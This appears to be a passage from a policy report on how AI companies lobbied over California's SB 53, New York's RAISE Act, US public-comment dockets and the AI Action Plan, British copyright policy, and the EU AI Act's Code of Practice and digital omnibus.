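The late amendments would be ideal for process tracing if more were known about who requested each one. A spokesman for Wiener said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener couldn't recall many details and his staff said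 they couldn't answer. Companies may have asked for the lower fine, but Newsom's office may also have wanted it, or Wiener may have offered it to avoid another veto.

If companies did cause the cuts, and they were against the public interest, Carpenter and Moss would probably call the result weak capture. They use the term for a rule that industry has made worse but that still leaves the public better off than no rule would. They reserve strong capture for cases where the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely.

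Some of SB 53 may reflect agreement rather than influence. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made safety commitments that the law turned into legal duties, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. A company already keeping those commitments would have had little reason to fight a law that required its competitors to do the same.

### New York and the 2026 campaigns

New York's RAISE Act was the next test. Its sponsors, including Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 allowed 15 days, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Once California had acted, developers had an obvious interest in the same terms everywhere, so general capture would have predicted a veto in New York or a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after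 negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, but it kept the 72-hour deadline. The companies' wish for uniform rules probably had some influence, though a governor might also think it sensible not to make businesses follow two different laws.

By then Bores was running for Congress and had become the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An industry that had already captured policy and agreed on what it wanted would have had little reason to fund opposing campaigns before the November elections.

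Counting each side's winning candidates would be a poor measure of its influence, because campaign groups often support people who would have won anyway. The 8 measures in the invented example present the same problem, since officials had already announced them. But when money does change an election, its effect can be very hard to detect later. A legislator who already shares a donor's views when they enter Congress doesn't need lobbying, so their votes will look like agreement.

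## What written submissions changed in the United States and Britain

Companies' responses to consultations are the easiest part of their lobbying to study, because governments usually publish them and anyone can compare them with what officials later decided. American researchers have made such comparisons for decades, but they have had less to compare on AI because many federal requests for comment on the subject haven't yet led to a regulation.

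### How often comments change American rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments had an important influence on the content of the final rules, and that influence was greater when business sent a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little evidence of such a bias, so the result disappointed people who hoped open dockets would make rulemaking more democratic.

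Agencies often reply to a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect themselves in court while still writing the rule they want. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overestimate the company's influence.

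The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose an agency cites a trade association 30 times and changes its rule after 10 of those citations. The agency has rejected most of what the association wanted, but if it changed nothing for a consumer group, business still had more influence.

A Mercatus Center paper, *When Will They Listen*, looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording led to a change more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. A policy team may therefore succeed more often by presenting what it wants as a clarification. Such a change could greatly benefit the company, since a slightly narrower definition can exempt a product from a rule entirely.

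Some comments are probably written with a later court case in mind. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent very long ones that seemed intended for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. A company that fails to persuade the agency can use that material to challenge the rule in court.

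Lobbyists may also do their most important work before the docket opens. Susan Webb Yackee (2014), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied the off-the-record conversations lobbyists have with regulators who are still drafting a proposal. Lobbyists can use these conversations to shape the proposal or to keep a subject off the agenda, in which case there will be no comments on it to study.

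*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the administration has since curtailed public participation in rulemaking, often on environmental subjects, so that it can deregulate quickly. If agencies invite fewer comments, private contact with officials will matter more, and companies generally have more of it than charities do.

### What commenters cite when they write about AI

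If companies were using comments for information capture, we would expect them to send officials more technical material than other commenters do. Tran and colleagues checked this by counting the sources commenters cited.

The team searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. It kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were closely related to AI and were followed by a government response such as a report or guidance. The team collected 13,698 comments, including 146 unpublished ones it got through freedom-of-information requests. It then dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four fifths of them from individuals, and removed duplicates, campaign letters and unreadable files. That left 2,664 comments, of which businesses had sent 709, more than any other group.

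The team marked the citations in 101 comments by hand as an answer key, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from the full set. When tested against the key, the model found about 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The team sorted 26,540 citations into websites (54%), research articles (20%), government documents (19%) and legal sources (6%). It also estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length, allowing for differences between dockets and between organisations.

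| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles, relative to business | Government documents, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
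| Universities | 9.6 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† |

† The difference from business is not statistically significant.

Comments from every kind of non-business organisation contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also note that companies calling for evidence-based policy supply rather little evidence in their comments.

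The result counts against a simple version of the theory that companies fill the docket with studies nobody else can match. However, the comparison holds length constant, and very long comments can themselves overwhelm an agency. In the team's model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would cite about as many sources. Companies may also leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cite legal sources more than three times as often as businesses do.

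The study does not cover private meetings, where a company can show officials a technical presentation that never appears in a docket. A company might cite little in its comment because its staff have already explained the subject in person.

Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited work by their own organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A regulator worried about commenters promoting their own work should therefore look at particular organisations, most of which are not companies.

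When businesses cited their own research, 75 of the 117 citations (64.1%) were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. Universities cited their own research much more often, but most of it had been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues offer this difference only as a direction for further study, which seems right given the small numbers. Preprints are also normal in AI research and made up 42% of all research citations, with no reliable difference between kinds of commenter.

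Tran and colleagues borrow the term "honest broker" from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who used it for an expert who widens the choices open to policymakers, as opposed to an "issue advocate", who narrows them. They classify civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source more often than businesses do. This is the least convincing part of the paper, since a campaign group can cite forty sources that all support the same ban. The team didn't record what commenters recommended or how they used their sources, and couldn't test whether the citations affected regulators.

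### Requests for the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in a national AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that published the replies, lists 10,068. At five minutes each, one official working full time would have needed about 21 weeks to read them all. The plan came out in July, about 19 weeks after the deadline for replies. A team could have read them all in that time, but it probably gave some replies much more attention than others.

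The administration had made its views clear before anyone submitted comments. In January President Trump had signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. The administration asked for comments on how to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Lynne Parker of the White House science office called the request a first step toward "American AI dominance", as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*.

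The companies wrote with this audience in mind. OpenAI (2025) put the line from Trump's order at the top of its letter, and Anthropic (2025) opened by supporting the effort to strengthen "America's dominance". Many of the requests fitted the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position, according to Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025). Some of the influence may have run from the administration to the companies, because a company has good reason to emphasise requests that officials already favour. But OpenAI had taken most of its proposals from an economic blueprint it had already published.

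Google also responded, with a focus on investment and energy. The table compares the three companies' main requests with the final plan.

| Subject | What the companies wanted | What the July plan proposed | The administration's position before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | All three: faster permits for energy projects | Faster permits | Already a priority from Trump's first day in office |
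| State laws | OpenAI: relief from state rules for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme. Google: concern about differing state laws | Steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules | Against burdensome rules in general |
| Export controls | Anthropic: tighter controls on chips. OpenAI: easier exports to more countries. Google: no undue disadvantage for American companies | Stricter enforcement, and more exports to allies | Chip controls on China already existed |
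| Government testing | Anthropic: keep the US safety institute. OpenAI: rework it as the centre of a voluntary partnership | Testing by CAISI for national security risks | No announced decision on the institute's future |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google: continued freedom to train on copyrighted material | No recommendation | No announced policy |

The companies' submissions match the AI Action Plan most closely on energy, but this match is the weakest evidence of influence. Anthropic wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027, because it expected that training a single leading model would by then take about five gigawatts. OpenAI proposed special zones with quicker permits, and Google also wanted simpler permitting, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). But on his first day back in office, Trump had signed an order to expand energy production, and Anthropic praised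 this effort in its submission. After the plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the recommendations "reflect" its submission. They do, but on energy the submission also reflected the administration's existing policy.

OpenAI suggested that companies voluntarily share information about their models with the federal government and let it test them. In return, they would get protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, such as those in California's vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law. Just Security reports that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, also complained about differing state laws.

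The plan proposed using federal money as pressure, which gave OpenAI much less than it had asked for. The proposal also closely resembled the infrastructure-fund penalty in the last version of the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier, so officials could easily have taken the idea from Congress.

The companies disagreed about export controls, so no plan could have satisfied all of them. A Biden administration rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and abolish the country limits. Middle-tier buyers could order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted to lower that number. Google wanted the Commerce Department to avoid "undue competitive disadvantages" for American providers.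 The department announced in May that it would scrap the whole rule, which made OpenAI's and Anthropic's detailed requests irrelevant.

Anthropic had also asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. The government began requiring a licence for those sales in April, a month after Anthropic's submission, but said in July that it would allow them again. As with DigitalEurope's request on personal data, whether Anthropic succeeded depends on when a researcher judges the outcome. After the plan's release, Anthropic wrote that strict export controls were still a crucial next step.

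Testing may be the area where submissions were most likely to have influenced policy, because the administration hadn't announced its plans. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, and the safety institute could well have been abolished too. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute, build on its agreements with companies and give testers access to classified computing. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a "front door" through which companies could deal with the whole federal government. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, and the July plan assigned it to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

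The companies had an obvious interest in this result, but so did security officials who wanted to know what Chinese models could do. The institute's work with American companies also remained voluntary, as OpenAI had proposed. Anthropic, by contrast, had said developers should eventually have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks.

Even a specific match can be hard to interpret. In one smaller proposal, Anthropic wanted AI companies and intelligence agencies to exchange warnings through something like the information-sharing centres that already serve industries such as energy and finance. The plan proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, but the Department of Homeland Security would lead it and use it to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure. Officials may have adapted Anthropic's suggestion or copied a type of organisation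 they already knew.

The companies asked for a great deal on copyright, but the plan did not explicitly grant any of it. OpenAI argued that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost the protection of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Google wanted to keep the same freedom for publicly available material, according to MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025). People in creative industries campaigned against these demands. Two of the letters that Tran and colleagues removed as near-duplicates came from workers in animation and entertainment, who blamed OpenAI and Google for seeking "special carve outs in copyright law".

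The plan's omission of copyright wasn't necessarily a defeat for the companies. The artists needed the government to act, but the companies were already training models on copyrighted material and defending the practice in court, so they could continue unless a judge or Congress stopped them.

### Britain's preferred option on copyright

The British government stated its preferred policy when it opened its consultation on AI and copyright in December 2024, unlike the White House, which had asked an open question. It favoured a new exception that would let AI developers copy protected works without permission for data mining (analysing them with software to find patterns), unless the owner had opted out by reserving the rights.

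OpenAI criticised this option in its letter to the White House. It argued that opt-outs in the EU make access to data less predictable and particularly hurt small companies with limited budgets, and that Britain would create the same barriers. It also asked the American government to try to prevent "less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms". A company that dislikes a British proposal can thus ask Washington to press its case, and people who read only the responses to the British consultation would not learn of the request.

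As with SB 53, whether a party would have gained or lost depends on the baseline. British law already had an exception for data mining, but only for non-commercial research. The government's preferred option would have given AI developers more freedom than existing law did, but less than OpenAI had requested. An author who wanted developers to buy a licence every time would have had less protection than under existing law, and less than they wanted.

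### California's published changes

California explained more fully than the White House what it did with the replies. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state on AI. Their team published a draft with a feedback form in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) then summarised the criticism and listed what the team had changed.

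| Part of the draft | Some of the criticism | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from other industries | AI companies cooperate more on safety than tobacco and fossil fuel companies did | More on rewards and penalties, and on helping companies deal with competing incentives |
| Transparency | Disclosure has costs and needs a clear purpose; some of it should stay non-public | More on purpose and on free-speech challenges to compulsory disclosure; whistleblower protection for people who are not employees |
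| Reporting of harmful incidents | Key terms lack precise definitions, and reporting would be costly | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |
| Which developers to regulate | Disagreement about using the computing power that goes into training a model | Stronger criticism of using computing power alone |

Several of these changes would suit AI companies. A narrow definition of an incident means fewer reports, and the passage on free speech would help a company challenge a disclosure law in court. Other changes would not suit them, such as protecting whistleblowers who aren't employees, which makes it easier for contractors to expose a company. The team also clarified that the legal protections it discussed for safety research were for outside researchers, not AI companies.

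Bommasani and colleagues didn't attribute the feedback to individuals, because the form had led people to expect privacy. The complaint about the comparison with tobacco sounds like a company's, but a professor might also think the comparison unfair. Bommasani and colleagues also made some of the changes because of their own further review and the pace of events in AI, and they still disagreed with many of the criticisms. To trace a change back to a company, outsiders would need to know both who made each comment and how it was used. The White House published the replies to its consultation but didn't have to explain how it used them, and California explained its changes without showing whose comments led to them.

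A company that got its wording into the report would still have had to persuade the legislature. The final version advised against using general measures of company size to decide whom to regulate, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model. But three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses a developer's revenue to assign most of its duties.

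## What companies obtained in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act took years to draft, and journalists and campaigners have obtained some of the papers that companies sent to officials during that time. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Systems for sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, count as high-risk and are subject to strict requirements. Companies whose models could serve almost any purpose therefore had a strong interest in how the Act classified those models.

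### OpenAI's seven-page paper

Three OpenAI employees first met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. They worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on documents from freedom-of-information requests. A Commission source said OpenAI did not explain what good regulation would look like.

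In September OpenAI answered that question in a seven-page paper for officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. OpenAI asked for four things, including freedom to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first. The table shows what became of the other three requests in the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 and in the law adopted a year later.

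| OpenAI's request | Parliament's version, 2023 | The adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Separate, lighter duties for "foundation models" | A separate chapter for general-purpose models |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work, and rely on labelling | No such amendment | Providers must mark AI-generated content |
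| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions | An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks |

Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for." She was right on these three points, but Microsoft and Google, both far larger companies, had already lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use rather than on those that build the general model. Officials would still have heard much the same argument if OpenAI had sent nothing.

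Some governments had also taken this view before OpenAI sent its paper. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the negotiations among member states, circulated a draft under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. But in December 2022, three months after OpenAI sent its paper, the governments agreed on a position that would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes. If the paper was meant to persuade the Council, it doesn't seem to have worked at first.

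Parliament introduced the separate category after ChatGPT had made these models famous. The category also brought duties that OpenAI had not requested in 2022, such as disclosing whether a model's training data included copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category.

There was also a legal reason for the category. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act borrows its method from product-safety law and classifies systems by their intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it never fitted the scheme very well. OpenAI alone probably made little difference to how these models were classified, although the three companies together may have made a large difference.

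The exemption for minor uses is somewhat better evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the request was more specific and came before the change. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But any company selling software to recruiters or schools would have wanted the same exemption.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and Anthropic later said much the same about its draft bill. Even when officials invite a company to comment, the company chooses what to request. OpenAI described its own safeguards at length and seemed to suggest that they were enough to keep its systems from being classified as high-risk. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted about these safeguards but refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

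By the spring of 2023, Sam Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. In May he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI had also been briefing officials, and at a meeting that March its staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and explained that it could be instructed to refuse questions about making dangerous substances. This was correct, but researchers have shown that users can get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts.

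In November 2023, a month before negotiators settled the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers. The final deal kept binding duties but stated them in general terms and left the details to a Code of Practice, which gave companies a second chance to argue over what the duties meant.

### Who could talk to the drafters

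According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, thirteen experts appointed by the Commission started drafting the Code in September 2024, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. It reports that the Commission approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in drafting the Code, but invited only a little over 30 to the providers' workshops. Fifteen of those were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral also attended.

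The other organisations joined large online meetings. They had to submit questions through an app, where participants voted on them, and the Commission's AI Office normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said there was no chat function and that people could react to other speakers only with emojis. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Some said the Commission never sent them the minutes it had promised from the providers' workshops.

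Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names that appeared on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That may fairly describe the written feedback, but it is hard to reconcile with workshops that only one group could attend.

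Separate workshops made sense because the drafters needed to know whether companies could carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Commission gave the model providers direct access, but it also included civil society, which the Act didn't require.

In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Providers did make up fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations, but a majority gives the other participants little influence if they can't question the drafters or easily find one another.

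The imbalance may have grown toward the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission was holding bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and had given them exclusive access to the latest text. The article is an opinion piece, but Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year.

### The consultants

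The Commission also hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, as consultants to help run the process. People who dealt with them told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award in 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services and described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

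Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict, though they might be politically problematic. The consultants' role in summarising comments is probably the biggest concern, because when hundreds of organisations respond to a draft, a busy expert may read little besides the summary. But the campaigners did not show that any consultant had left out or softened a comment, and the companies could reach the experts directly anyway.

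In 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because both had a commercial interest in the rules.

The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission but can't cancel a contract, so even a successful complaint about the consultants would have left the Code as it was. In 2020 an earlier Ombudsman examined a contract for the asset manager BlackRock to study how banking supervisors should treat environmental and social risks. She concluded that the Commission should have checked more carefully for conflicts of interest, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. BlackRock still completed the study.

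### Copyright in three versions

The lobby group BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code. A campaigner who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation of their models, but had resisted far more strongly on copyright.

The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, would have required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected in their lobbying papers that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof", because a company would have to show it had complied before anyone accused it of anything. The third draft, from March 2025, was much less strict.

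| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses in the company's terms |
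| Telling the public how the company respects opt-outs | A commitment to publish information | A weaker commitment | Encouragement to publish a summary of the company's copyright policy |

Corporate Europe Observatory published its report before the Code was final, and its main conclusion, that the companies had won a much weaker Code, is only partly right. The drafters conceded even more to the companies on datasets after the third draft. The final Code does not specifically require a developer that trains on a dataset compiled by someone else to ask where the books came from, although copyright law still applies. The final text is firmer on output, because it requires safeguards to prevent infringement, while the third draft asked for a "reasonable effort", which could fail to prevent it.

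The softening of the second draft matches the companies' objections in both content and timing, but the drafters also had a legal reason for it. The trade association CCIA argued in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, that a code meant to help companies comply with the Act should not add new duties to it. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. It does not mention due diligence on other people's datasets, so a cautious lawyer might have cut that measure without any lobbying.

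The summary disappointed authors, who often can't tell whether a company has used their work. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without a list of every title, writers could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. The final Code doesn't require such a list.

CCIA was still unhappy with the third draft because it covered models that companies were developing but might never sell, and because it required outside assessments, which CCIA said negotiators had explicitly rejected when they wrote the Act. The final Code still calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions, so the companies got less of what they wanted on testing than on copyright.

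Politicians were also pressing for lighter rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, a month before the third draft, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised there that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The US mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. It came too late to affect the third draft but may have influenced the final one. American companies probably encouraged their government to complain, though the Trump administration disliked European digital rules in general and may have needed little encouragement.

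### The threat not to sign

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to obey the Act. Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply, while other companies have to find their own methods and show that they work just as well.

Suppose proving compliance on its own would cost a company €5 million a year more than following a code limited to the Act's requirements. If the code added measures costing €3 million a year, the company should still be willing to sign, because it would save €2 million. If the added measures cost €8 million, it would do better not to sign. CCIA made a version of this argument when it warned that a demanding code would put signatories at a disadvantage to non-signatories.

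The drafters therefore had some room to ask for more than the legal minimum, but the political importance of getting big companies to sign reduced it. Some people in the EU had made those signatures "the currency of the Code's success", as Nemitz and Oueslati put it. This let companies ask for concessions that had little to do with the cost of complying. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without the companies would be "a joke", and that officials wanted to give them just enough to get them to sign.

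Companies that refused to sign the Code also faced little financial risk at first. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for another year.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and so avoided the copyright commitments. Meta refused, as it had said it would, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

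The need for signatures gave some reason to make concessions, because a company that signs accepts detailed commitments on subjects where the Act is vague. But the drafters did not depend on signatures as much as supporters of a softer code could claim. The Commission can give the Code "general validity" through a formal decision, which would make it the official way to judge compliance even for companies that refused to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to consider this, possibly with a stricter version. If the Commission had threatened to do so early on, companies would have gained less by staying out.

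A later dispute over energy suggests that concessions in the Code can be hard to reverse. The Act requires providers to keep information about how much energy their models consume, but the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption violates the law. The Commission had told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

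The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to defend this position and to explain how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right about its powers, a company that obtains a favourable sentence in the Code can keep it unless officials reject the entire document. There is no public evidence that a company requested the energy exemption, and the drafters may have included it because they thought some of the data did not exist.

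### The digital omnibus

On 3 July 2025, while the drafters were finishing the Code, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year delay, or "clock-stop", to the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission declined for the time being, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

Four months later it proposed to delay the high-risk rules after all, in the package known as the digital omnibus. The rules would start once standards and guidance were ready. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives the latest possible start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

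CCIA Europe (2026) called those dates appropriate but wanted them made definite, because companies could not plan around a start date that might move. It also asked for more time to meet the Act's transparency rules. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DigitalEurope said it had led industry's calls for simplification since early 2025. It wanted lawmakers to settle the timing first and then examine whether the Act worked at all.

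Parliament approved the final law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June.

| Subject | What companies wanted | The Commission's proposal | The adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Chief executives: a two-year delay. CCIA: fixed dates | A flexible start, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | A fixed start on the latest of the proposed dates |
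| Marking AI-generated content | CCIA: more time, for all the transparency rules | Until 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market | Until 2 December 2026 for those systems |
| General-purpose models | Chief executives: a two-year delay | No delay | No delay |

CCIA got the high-risk dates it supported, but the Commission had already proposed them as limits when CCIA wrote in January 2026. At most, CCIA can claim credit for turning them into fixed dates. It also asked for more time on marking AI-generated content, but companies got two months less than the Commission had offered.

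The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. The easiest way for companies to show that a high-risk system complies is to follow European technical standards, and those standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August. They missed the second deadline between the Commission's refusal in July and its proposal in November, so the missed deadline could explain the change of mind without any lobbying. But companies help to write these standards, so the industry had a part in the work that was late. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that company involvement could weaken the rules.

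The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes examined by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl closely matched the positions of big technology companies. All eight were Commission proposals, and they covered privacy law as well as the AI Act.

Parliament and the Council then made several changes to the AI Act that the companies had not requested. They banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. They also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery and let the Commission add AI requirements under the separate law on machines, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement republished by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The machinery change benefited European manufacturers more than OpenAI or Google.

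Some of the less visible proposals mattered more to AI companies. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* notes that the Commission wanted its AI Office to supervise many systems built on general-purpose models. A company that builds both the model and the product would deal mainly with one regulator instead of many national ones. The adopted law keeps this arrangement but leaves national authorities in charge of areas such as policing, border control and banking. A single regulator is more convenient for a company, but it may also be better staffed and harder to ignore.

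The EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal to drop public registration for exempted systems would undermine accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The Council's announcement does not list this change among the main parts of the final law.

People who want lighter regulation were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". The delay leaves most of those demands in place and gives companies more time to prepare for them or lobby against them.

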